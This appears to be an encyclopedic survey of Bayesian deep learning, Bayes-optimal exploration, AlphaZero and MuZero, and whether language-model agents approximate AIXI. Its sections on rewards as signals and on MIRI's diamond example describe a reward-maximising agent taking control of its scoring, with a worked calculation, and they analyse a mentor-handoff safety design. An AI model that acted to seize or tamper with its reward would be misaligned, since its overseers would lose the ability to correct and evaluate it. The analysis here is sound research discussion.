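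Inaccurate sampling was one possible cause of the cold posterior effect. To test this, Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from small networks drawn from the prior. Their sampler agreed with HMC, and both predicted best at T = 1. Probability theory guarantees that T = 1 is best on average when the data come from the assumed model and prior. They also found that a typical network drawn from the standard prior favoured the same few classes for almost every photograph, but changing the prior's width did not remove the cold posterior effect.

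Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each photograph. The effect disappeared without augmentation. The formula for the posterior does not count the extra information in these copies, and sharpening may partly make up for this. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of three causes alone: augmentation, an unsuitable prior, or careful selection of the data. Selection matters because benchmark datasets often keep only the images on which human labellers agree, so the labels are more reliable than the model assumes.

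*Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that selection explains only part of the effect, and that the conditions that produce it have been hard to identify. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a cold posterior can help only if the ordinary one underfits the data. These explanations are compatible. In each, the assumed model or prior misdescribes how the data arose, and computing the posterior more accurately does not correct that.

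### Is Bayesian deep learning still needed?

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that deep learning needs Bayesian methods because large models are often confidently wrong. Their example is a chatbot that gave the wrong name for the chemical formula of sulfuric acid and said it was "100% confident". They expect Bayesian methods to be most useful where data are scarce or differ from the training data. But they concede that if measuring uncertainty takes much more computation than ordinary training, it may be wiser to use that computation to improve predictions.

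Participants in a November 2024 seminar debated the role of Bayesian methods in modern AI without reaching a consensus, according to *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues. Critics said that Bayes' theorem is meant for beliefs about the real world, and that nobody has real beliefs about individual network weights. They also said that simpler ways to measure uncertainty often need less computation, such as conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set the width of its error margins. Defenders blamed the approximations and priors rather than the theorem, and said that Bayesian methods remain valuable for adapting a large model to a small dataset.

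At the same seminar, Laurence Aitchison argued that pretraining a language model does not need a posterior over weights. If the model sees each piece of text only once, every training example is also a test on unseen data, so overfitting is not a concern. Aitchison concluded that ordinary training is then equivalent to Bayesian averaging. The argument does not cover training that repeats examples many times, as most fine-tuning on small datasets does, and Aitchison considered Bayesian methods easier to apply there.

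The most confident recent defence is Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* Sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training. They report that it now takes about as long, provided that each run starts from an already trained network. They collected these results:

| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Alternative | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
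| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 0.90 (ensemble) | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Accuracy | 0.77 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log loss | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar inputs (1 is perfect) | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Log loss on English | 4.20 (ordinary training) | 4.40 |

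Sampling improved the estimates of uncertainty much more than the accuracy, and it made the language model slightly worse at predicting English. Every prediction also requires running all the sampled networks, which Sommer and Rügamer estimate can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running one. They want researchers to compress many samples into a few, and they admit that the benefit for open-ended text generation is still unclear. Sampling is therefore well supported for medium-sized classifiers whose users need reliable probabilities, but unproven for large language models. Newer variational methods are also still at a small scale. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) tested one on networks of two to four layers.

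### Bayes-optimal exploration

An agent that chooses its own actions can reduce its uncertainty as well as measure it. In a Bayes-adaptive decision problem, the agent has a prior over possible environments, and the state includes its current beliefs. Each action can earn reward, change the environment and change the agent's beliefs. Bayes' rule determines how the beliefs change after each outcome, so expectimax can find the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward under the prior. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent under the universal prior.

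For example, an agent might play a slot machine with two arms, each of which pays one coin with an unknown probability. At the start, the agent considers every probability equally likely. Its beliefs then depend on four counts, the wins and losses on each arm.

| Pulls so far | Possible histories | Different belief states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 64 | 20 |
| 4 | 256 | 35 |
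| 10 | 1,048,576 | 286 |

Planning 100 pulls of a two-armed bandit with win-or-lose payoffs involves about 4.4 million belief states, which an ordinary computer can handle. With ten arms, there are about 5 × 10²¹ belief states after 100 pulls. In the 1970s, John Gittins found a shortcut for discounted rewards that continue forever, which is to calculate an index for each arm separately and pull the arm with the highest index. This method requires the arms to be independent, and most environments don't have that structure.

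Suppose arm A has paid a coin on 10 of 18 pulls and nobody has tried arm B. The estimated chances of a win are (10 + 1) / (18 + 2) = 0.55 for A and 0.5 for B, so with one pull left the Bayes-optimal agent chooses A. With two pulls left, it tries B first. If B wins, the agent stays with B, whose estimated chance of a win is now 2/3, and if B loses, it switches to A. This earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108 coins on average, compared with 1.10 for pulling A twice.

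Practical methods replace this calculation with simpler rules, such as Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's beliefs. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, point out that Thompson sampling therefore takes each action with the probability that that action is best, given those beliefs. In the example, it pulls B 45% of the time, even on the last pull, when the information can no longer be used. Arumugam and colleagues attribute its popularity to its simplicity and good theoretical guarantees. A deep network has no posterior to draw from, so in 2016 Ian Osband and colleagues used an ensemble of value estimates instead.

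Another approach adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions, as ρUCT does inside its search tree. The standard version for slot machines tries every arm once before comparing them, so it would also pull B when only one pull remained. For Atari games, where almost every screen is new, Marc Bellemare and colleagues calculated a bonus in 2016 from how unexpected a screen was under a model related to context-tree weighting. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, their agent reached 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without the bonus.

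The simplest way to explore is to take random actions. DQN did so 10% of the time during most of its training, regardless of what it had already learned. This works when rewards are frequent. But if a reward requires 20 particular presses in a row on a machine with four buttons, random pressing produces the sequence about once in 10¹² attempts.

Meta-learned exploration stays closest to the ideal. It takes a network with a memory and trains it on many random environments to maximise its total reward over each whole attempt, including the steps it uses for learning. The policy that maximises the average of this total is Bayes-optimal for the distribution of training environments. The earlier tests on simple slot machines showed that such networks can come very close to this policy. In harder environments, the network must try the informative actions by chance before training can reinforce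 them, and there is usually no exact solution to compare the network with.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

Exact planning is hard even when the rules are known. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 10¹²³ possible sequences of 80 moves, counting both players' moves. In two-player games, the exact planner assumes the opponent makes the best reply, whereas expectimax averages over the possible replies.

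AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability P(a) to each legal move a, along with an estimate of who will win. The search then simulates moves with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, N counts the visits to the position, N(a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the search takes the network's estimate of the winner and stops, whereas ρUCT continues with random moves.

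AlphaZero's network learned from its search. In self-play, the program ran 800 simulations before each move. If 600 of them began with the same move, training pushed the network to give that move a probability of 75%. Training also pushed it to predict the final result of the game. This applied amortised inference to planning, because the network stored the results of earlier searches and later searches started from better guesses.

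MuZero, which followed in 2019, did not need the rules for its search. It learned a model that predicts only the rewards, good moves and expected result that the planner uses. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. Search with a learned model had failed in the earlier Pong experiments, where the model had to predict every pixel.

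AlphaZero's limited search can miss the best move, which an exact planner would always choose, because it depends on the network's judgement. With c = 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of less than 0.003 after 800 simulations, so the search will ignore it if another move looks clearly better, even if the untried move wins by force. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues exploited such errors by training an opponent against KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on AlphaZero's design. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts then learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

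AlphaZero simulates the real rules, so in a finite game enough additional search would eventually correct its errors. MuZero lacks this guarantee because more search finds better plans only for its learned model, which may be wrong. The original MuZero also predicted a single outcome for each action, so it left out expectimax's averaging over chance. MuZero's search does not update the model on imagined observations, so it cannot calculate the value of information. Like AlphaZero, it relies on random noise to explore.

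Training a network on its own search results works but has only a heuristic justification, according to *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes a theoretical agent, Self-AIXI, that does no long-range planning. It keeps a Bayesian mixture over policies as well as environments, uses it to predict its own future actions, and picks the best next action given those predictions. The paper proves that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's if a technical condition holds, and conjectures that it does. An approximation using context trees beat a planning version in three test environments and tied in two. Replacing search with learning therefore need not sacrifice optimality in the long run, but the proof relies on exact Bayesian updating over policies, which AlphaZero and MuZero do not do.

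### Why prediction kept its ideal

The mixture over sources is at least as hard to compute directly as the other ideals. Two features of its training made it approachable.

| Ideal | Cheap examples to learn from | Loss that is lowest at the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture prediction | Yes, the next symbol in each sequence | Yes, log loss |
| Posterior over weights | No, each sample takes a long run | Only for variational inference, and only if its simple family includes the posterior |
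| Bayes-optimal exploration | Only the rewards of actions the agent has taken | Yes, if training covers many environments drawn from the prior |
| Exact planning | Only approximate ones, from a limited search | No, the training target is the search's own result |

A network learning to predict can use every symbol to adjust its probabilities, but an exploring agent cannot tell from a low total reward which action was the mistake or what another would have earned. AlphaZero avoided part of this problem by using search to produce a better target for every move, which may explain why planning survived in a weakened form while exact exploration mostly did not.

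Training examples for approximating the posterior over weights are easy to generate only at small scale. Prior-fitted networks learn to make predictions averaged over a posterior by training on millions of artificial tables, each of which is a complete training set. Doing this for a large language model would require each example to be as large as the model's entire training text.

The sources in a prediction task also match the prior, because the training data define both. The usual prior over weights, by contrast, is a bell curve chosen for convenience, not derived from real photographs or text. The closest equivalent for weights is the artificial-data experiment by Wenzel and colleagues, where the data came from the prior and the ordinary posterior needed no sharpening.

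## Whether language-model agents approximate AIXI

AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner. Language models are the most general predictors anyone has built, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train them to act over long tasks. AIXI Labs, a London non-profit that works on AI safety, studies whether this combination leads towards AIXI. Its core team is Cole Wyeth, Aram Ebtekar and AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter. In its launch announcement in July 2026, AIXI Labs wrote that it expects long-horizon agents that keep learning from reward to converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. In the discussion below the announcement, a team member called language models the best known approximation of AIXI.

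In the announcement, the team adds that the claim needs to be more rigorous, and that they are unsure how such agents will approach AIXI and how closely.

### The case for the predictor

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that leading models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They start from a counting argument. Suppose an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range, and we know that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but about 2.9 × 10²⁰ functions fit the three examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. For instance, the function that gives the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits the examples, and it turns 0 into 9.

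A predictor that does better than chance must therefore favour some functions before it sees any data. Experience with earlier functions does not remove this need, because the same counting argument applies to the whole series of problems. Language models do well on many new tasks, so their design and training must favour functions like those that occur in the world.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose that it is short programs, with length measured relative to what the predictor can already look up. For example, the text of *Hamlet* counts as short if a short command can download it. This also answers part of the objection that "short" depends on the programming language, because any language the predictor can look up counts as background information. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can beat this form of Solomonoff induction only by as many bits as its code contains about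 the data beyond the background information. A predictor that wins by 1,000 bits must therefore have about 1,000 bits of information about the data built into its code.

The theorem describes an ideal with unlimited computing time, so the link to real networks needs separate evidence. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that wide networks with random weights disproportionately often compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Transformers that write out intermediate steps also come closer to general-purpose computers. Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A narrow network is not the same as a short program, and they leave open whether the preference extends to all short programs and how it affects practical training methods.

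### From predictor to agent

Even a perfect universal predictor would be only one part of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI's recipe would add explicit planning, including search at the time of use. They also judge that Universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

AIXI Labs' MC-AIXI-LLM idea would add the planning directly. A reader of the announcement suggested repeating the MC-AIXI-CTW work with a language model that proposes possible actions and writes programs to calculate the reward, and the team replied that this was basically its own idea. Presumably the language model would also replace the context trees as the predictor. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent would simulate many continuations before each action, but it would score them with the reward program. With five candidate actions, 100 simulations of each and 2,000 tokens per simulation, one decision would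 take a million tokens. The team says it will not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, advocate against it.

Most language-model agents are trained by reinforcement learning to produce good actions directly, without searching in this way. The argument for convergence on AIXI is strongest for these agents. As with meta-learned exploration, training on many environments pushes the network towards the Bayes-optimal policy for that mix, and AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for the universal prior. As developers train on longer and more varied tasks, the policy that training aims at should come to resemble AIXI's.

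However, developers choose the mix of tasks, and nothing ensures that it weights environments by program length. The weighting matters because some universal priors make AIXI stick to a bad policy forever. The claim that agents converge to "some version of AIXI" is therefore of little use for predicting their behaviour unless it specifies the prior.

### Planning with an imperfect predictor

An agent that plans with a learned predictor also chooses where that predictor is used. Suwandi worked out in October 2026 how this affects the errors. Training draws environments from a prior while a fixed policy chooses the actions. Two quantities describe how good the training was:

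- η is the predictor's excess log loss over the exact Bayesian mixture, in bits per episode.
- κ is the largest factor by which the new policy makes any situation more likely than it was in training. A situation here means a full history together with the next action. If training took an action 10% of the time and the agent always takes it, κ is 10.

For an environment of complexity K, the total squared error of the predictions is at most

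2 ln 2 × (K + κ × η × 2^K).

Without κ, this is the bound for a predictor that only watches. Suwandi proves that the product is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a constant. With η = 0.01, κ = 10 and K = 10,

κ × η × 2^K = 10 × 0.01 × 1,024 ≈ 102.

Such a number can arise in an environment like those in the proof, which first outputs a string that has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the mixture and then outputs zeros forever. After the string, the training policy switches to a particular action in one episode out of ten, while the new policy always does. Training therefore reaches this branch once in 10,240 episodes. If the predictor gives 50/50 odds on the next 102 outputs there, its average loss rises by at most 102 / 10,240, or about 0.01 bits. But when the new policy runs in this environment, the predictor makes all 102 bad predictions. Each has a squared error of ½, for a total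 of 51, whereas the exact mixture's total would be at most about 7.

The figure of 102 is an order-of-magnitude estimate of the error. The full upper bound for these values is about 156. The matching lower bound contains a constant that depends on the universal computer, and it holds for infinitely many environments but not all. Each extra bit of K doubles the product, so at K = 20 it is about 105,000.

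The factors κ and 2^K multiply fully only when the agent has already seen strong evidence of which environment it is in. If all the environments look alike up to each prediction, as in a single-step task, only the factor κ remains.

Prediction error also differs from lost reward. Suppose the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and κ covers both the policy the planner picks and the best available policy. Then the planner's loss, averaged over environments, is at most √(2 ln 2 × κ × η). In the example, this bound is 0.37 for any K.

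However, κ can be enormous, because a planner tends to pick the actions that its predictor overrates. Suppose a task consists of 20 presses on two buttons. Every sequence pays one coin with probability ½, except 20 presses of A, which pays with probability ¼. The predictor wrongly estimates that ¼ as ¾. Random pressing produces 20 presses of A about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. A planner that compares all the sequences will choose 20 presses of A, halving its expected reward.

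These planning results apply more directly to an agent like MC-AIXI-LLM than to one that produces its actions without simulating their outcomes. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own behaviour should also reduce κ, since training then covers the situations the agent reaches, but it does not correct mistakes about actions the agent avoids. If the agent always takes a safe action during training, with an average reward of 0.5, the predictor can be perfect on everything it has seen and still predict a reward of 0.1 for another action whose average reward is 0.9. The agent then keeps choosing the safe action and gets 0.4 less reward on average each time.

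Approximation errors also matter for safety designs based on AIXI. Golden Handcuffs, a proposal by Ebtekar and Michael Cohen, hands control to a mentor when the agent's expected reward falls below a threshold. Suwandi shows that an approximate agent is guaranteed to make the same decision as the ideal agent only if the ideal agent's expected reward is far enough from that threshold. If total reward ranges from −9 to 1 and the predictor's probability for any event can be off by up to 5 percentage points, the required distance is 0.5.

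All these bounds describe worst cases. For real language models, η is unknown, and κ is hardly easier to measure because it refers to full histories. The bounds show that a low average loss does not guarantee that an agent's plans are nearly as good as AIXI's, but they do not show that current agents make errors as large as the bounds allow.

### Learning from whole transcripts

AIXI's predictor receives the agent's actions as inputs and never predicts them. A language model usually learns from transcripts in which actions and results form one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse an agent of this kind, joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole sequence and then plans with the resulting predictions.

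In joint AIXI, an action counts as evidence about the environment. Suppose a model learns from records of people using machines with two buttons, A and B. Only one button pays on each machine, and each is equally likely to be the one. The users pressed the paying button 90% of the time because they could see a label that the records leave out. So 90% of the records that start with A come from machines where A pays, and the same is true of B. An agent that plans with these predictions expects a 90% chance of a payout from either button, but its real chance is 50%. AIXI's predictor would give 50%, because it does not treat the choice of button as evidence about the machine. In this example the first press shows which button pays, but some first actions cannot be undone. Suwandi's results also exclude such records, since they assume that the training policy uses no information missing from the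 history.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove that joint prediction can fail even in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action. AIXI's predictor learns this rule whatever the agent does, but for some sequences of actions the joint predictor never becomes reliably certain of it. Those sequences are uncomputable, and an adversary chooses them in the proof, so joint AIXI might never produce one itself.

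The universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to one also removes the failure, and the joint predictor then learns every deterministic environment, whichever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem. A language model's probabilities always add up to one, so hidden information in the records is probably the more serious concern for real agents.

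### Statistical compression or universal induction

Zenil and colleagues reject the claim about the predictor, arguing that language models compress data statistically and do not estimate Solomonoff's prior. They measured how far language models fell behind a simple counting rule, and also ran a small experiment on finding rules. They chose 48 rules from 11,250, showed each method the first 16 bits a rule produced, and asked for the next 64.

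| Method | Share of the next bits correct |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on the 16 bits | 54.4% |
| Mixture of all matching rules, weighted by program length | 65.4% |
| Mixture of all matching rules, weighted equally | 74.8% |

This is weak evidence against language models, because the transformer had seen only those 16 bits, while the mixtures started from a list that contained the right rule. The experiment is not evidence for Solomonoff's weights either, since equal weights did better.

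Zenil and colleagues measured the effect of post-training, which bears more directly on agents. On their scale, 0 means that a model's losses follow program length, as in a Solomonoff-style mixture, and 1 means that they follow the counting rule. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.06 before post-training, 0.07 after instruction tuning and 0.11 as a reasoning model, and a 30-billion-parameter model went from 0.14 to 0.20. Post-training did not move either model towards Solomonoff's prior. Both models were already near that end of the scale, which would support the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction if the scale were reliable. But the researchers caution that the scores depend largely on how much probability a model gives to symbols that the test discards, and change with the formatting of the digits.

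Wan and Mei give the most direct reply, arguing that reducing a language model's loss amounts to finding shorter programs. A language model together with a code for a particular text is a program that prints the text. If training reduces the loss on that text from 1,000 bits to 900, the code becomes 100 bits shorter and the program's weight in Solomonoff's mixture grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but point out that it covers only one family of programs. To conclude that the model's predictions match Solomonoff's, Wan and Mei have to assume that all the other programs contribute little.

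The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ebtekar and colleagues also hold that fitting the training data cannot by itself explain good predictions on new inputs, even if the data come from random programs. They expect the preference for short programs to come from the network's design and training method, and Zenil and colleagues allow that a network could learn something of this kind. Whether trained networks do so is an empirical question. Zenil and colleagues also exempt from their criticism recent systems that build and run explicit programs, which they no longer regard as purely statistical. Many language-model agents now routinely write and run code.

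### Rewards as signals

Another objection is that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face. A reader of the announcement by AIXI Labs agreed that one can define a series of agents that converge to AIXI, but saw little reason to think that the methods developers use will produce one. AIXI treats reward as the quantity to maximise, whereas developers use it to signal the behaviour they want. Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an agent that only maximises reward may prefer to interfere with how the reward is produced.

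Developers reduce this problem by training a model on human text first and then rewarding it over separate, fairly short episodes. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per episode and could spend one episode taking control of the scoring, after which it would earn 1 every time. It would lose 0.8 once and gain 0.2 in each later episode, so an agent that cares about its lifetime total, as AIXI does, would take control if more than four episodes remained afterward. Training that rewards each episode separately gives an agent no reason to make this trade.

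AIXI Labs' claim is about agents that learn continually over long horizons, so current training methods do not refute it. The team also says its central question is how to teach an agent to act for people without the agent corrupting the teaching, which is a closely related difficulty. The objector accepts that episodes may not stay short but expects developers to lengthen them only as far as rewards still reflect what people want.

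This is a good reason to doubt that developers will deliberately build something like AIXI. It gives less protection as episodes grow longer, because an agent can then benefit from taking control of the scoring within a single episode.

### Agents inside their environment

The definition of AIXI also assumes that the agent is outside its environment, a setup that Wyeth and Hutter compare to a person playing a video game. A language-model agent runs on a computer that its own actions can affect, often alongside other agents. Several theories drop the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment.

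Like a language-model agent, Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment's. It keeps separate priors for the two, so it does not treat its actions as evidence about the environment and avoids the mistake with the two buttons. The proof that it approaches AIXI's performance assumes that its hypotheses include an optimal policy.

One way to meet this condition uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Unlike AIXI, an agent with a reflective oracle includes itself among its hypotheses. Because one such oracle is limit computable, an ordinary program that makes random choices can approach the behaviour of this "reflective AIXI" if it runs long enough. Wyeth and Hutter note that nobody has proved this for AIXI itself.

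*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the approach to several agents, each of which reasons about environments that contain other universal agents. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012 by treating the agent as just a set of bits in the environment's memory, though Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. They consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. Its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would deal with an agent that improves itself, since much of the gain from self-improvement is faster computation.

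## Is an agent that cannot be run worth studying?

Theorists assume unlimited computing power for AIXI and most of its relatives, although nobody can build a machine that has it. People have long disagreed about whether this is a sensible way to study intelligence, and much of the disagreement is about the history of computer chess.

### Solving a problem in principle first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on AI safety, has made the fullest case for studying such agents. In a 2015 essay, it argued that some open problems in AI lack only an efficient solution, because people already know a program that would solve them on a large enough computer. For other problems, nobody could write such a program even for a computer the size of Jupiter. MIRI took this as a sign that people do not yet understand these problems, and chose to work on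 problems of this kind.

A version of AIXI with a limit on program length is a brute-force solution to learning from reward. If an indestructible box showed it pictures, asked questions about them and scored its answers, it would learn to answer very well.

Suppose the goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. AIXI would face two problems that more computing power would not fix. First, each of its hypotheses predicts what the agent will observe, but no part of a hypothesis is labelled as a carbon atom, so the agent cannot count the diamonds in a predicted future. Second, using a box that counts diamonds to score the agent does not help if the agent can open the box and change the score.

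AIXI is useful to this argument because its definition is precise enough to show what it leaves out. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses AIXI as both a foil and an inspiration. They feel they understand an agent outside its environment well, and want to understand an agent inside its environment equally well.

Hutter makes a more modest claim. He, Veness and their colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax principle in decision theory and to empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Such principles define the best choice when computation is unlimited, and designers then look for a feasible way to approximate it.

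### What chess programs took from perfect play

MIRI's main precedent for studying such agents is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside. He was right, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explained how a machine could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, then working backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best move. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

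IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, concedes that a solution in principle may leave decades of work, but argues that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less.

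Working chess programs kept Shannon's rule of working backwards, but they look only some moves ahead and apply it to estimates of who is winning. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies make White's moves worth +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the move worth +1.

The rule also made possible a later shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. If the program knows that one move is worth +1 and finds a reply that makes another move worth −7, it can reject the second move without examining the remaining replies. Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about 54,000 if the program examines the best moves first. It always gives the same result as the full search, but proving this requires a definition of what the full search computes.

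But perfect play gave programmers little help with the estimates. A perfect player needs only three values for a position: won, drawn or lost. Shannon imagined two such players looking at the pieces and immediately ending the game, with one resigning or both agreeing to a draw. If two moves both lead to a draw, a perfect player has no reason to prefer the one that sets the opponent harder problems. Shannon took his practical values from chess players' experience, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on. Unlike the values used in perfect play, these estimates can mislead during an exchange. Halfway through a trade of queens, one side is briefly a queen ahead, so the program has to keep searching until the position is quiet.

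The ideal also doesn't specify which moves to ignore. Shannon describes an experiment where a chess master chose a move after considering just 44 positions, and proposed that programs should search selectively too. He thought the program's main weakness was that it couldn't learn from its mistakes. AlphaZero later learned both how to evaluate positions and which moves to examine, though its search still assumed that the opponent would reply well.

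Shannon covered perfect play in a few sentences and devoted most of his paper to practical programs. A general solution was also not always necessary. In 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could win the chess ending of king and rook against king, using explicit rules for that ending alone.

Chess therefore supports Hutter's modest claim well, because programmers knew from the ideal what their search should approximate. It gives weaker support for using the same method on general intelligence. Chess has known rules, so programmers could test every idea by playing games. An agent in an unknown world also has to choose its hypotheses, and the theory of AIXI does not specify which ones to choose.

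### Limited resources as the hard part

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, by the AI researcher Pei Wang, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, AIXI addresses only the lack of knowledge, because it never has to economise on computation. Legg and Hutter objected that people do not normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which defends Wang's definition, answers that AIXI itself assumes unlimited resources.

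The rat example is a good argument about how to rate existing agents, but it does not show that a theory of how to build them can ignore resources. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter themselves note that chess can be largely reduced to brute-force search. The chess master was impressive mostly for knowing which 44 positions to consider, a skill that a player with unlimited computing power would not need.

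Russell and Subramanian made a related criticism in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had wanted researchers to work out what programs could do in principle before worrying about speed. Russell and Subramanian thought this was probably right in the field's early years. But a program that is right in principle may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose the correct chess move. They suspected that such designs are poor starting points for efficient ones, and that this was why engineers often ignored the theory and relied on trial and error.

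Later results fit their suspicion. MC-AIXI-CTW kept AIXI's structure, and its successors stayed small. Transformers learned to match context-tree weighting, although nobody programmed the trees or the Bayesian updates into them. The ideal correctly described the transformers' predictions but would have been a poor guide to designing the network.

Practice also advanced without much help from these theories, as even Legg and Hutter accept in the report they co-wrote. MIRI, anticipating this objection, accepted that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without probability theory. But it argued that they would then have lacked basic tools, such as a way to notice that a system can never learn something to which its prior gives zero probability. It also pointed out that DeepMind's founders counted Legg's thesis on machine intelligence among four signs that it was time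 to start work on general AI. This is evidence that the theory gave people confidence, but not that it supplied their methods. The deep Q-network, DeepMind's first major success, contains no Bayesian mixture and no planning.

A commenter on the 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach* argued that a problem that looks impossible even with vast computing power may rest on wrong assumptions, and suggested testing AI systems while they are still weak and developing the safest designs further. The essay gives a reason why testing may not be enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing on a simulated board would have missed this unless the simulation included radio waves.

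Defenders also have a partial answer to the charge that unlimited computation hides the hard part. *Unbounded analysis* considers an agent that must decide whether to build a successor. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly. That solution is too easy, because an agent can only simulate a successor smaller than itself. The article recommends turning the omitted difficulty into a new requirement. In this case, the agent must be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

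This advice works only if someone notices the omission, and nobody can expose it by running the program. An idealisation can also create its own difficulties, and the obstacle from Löb's theorem may be one. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, eventually concluded that their alignment research had failed. That is a poor result for the approach, though they do not think other methods have solved the problem either.

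### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian proposed putting the limits into the ideal itself. AIXI is the answer to the question of which actions are best. They asked which program is best for a given machine M and a given set of environments **E**:

best program = argmax(l) V(l, M, **E**), over every program l that M can run,

where V is the average value of what happens when M runs l in those environments. The time the program takes to think is part of the result, since the world moves on in the meantime. An agent that runs the best program is bounded-optimal. By definition it can be run, unlike AIXI.

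The paper includes a small example with three procedures for choosing an action:

- A takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2.
- B takes 5 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5.
- C takes 7 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.7.

A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent then has to use the best answer it has so far. If it has none, it gets nothing. C finishes in time 30% of the time, so running C alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The same calculation for other programs, and for a machine that is twice as fast, gives these values:

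| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| A, then B, then C | 0.25 | 0.435 |

C is the obvious choice with unlimited time. It is worse than B on the original machine but better than B on the faster one.

Russell and Subramanian used the same idea in a simple model of a mail-sorting machine, which must read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. Their method found the best sequence of neural networks. At about six letters a minute, that sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. They proved optimality only for sequences built from a given set of procedures, not for every program the machine could run.

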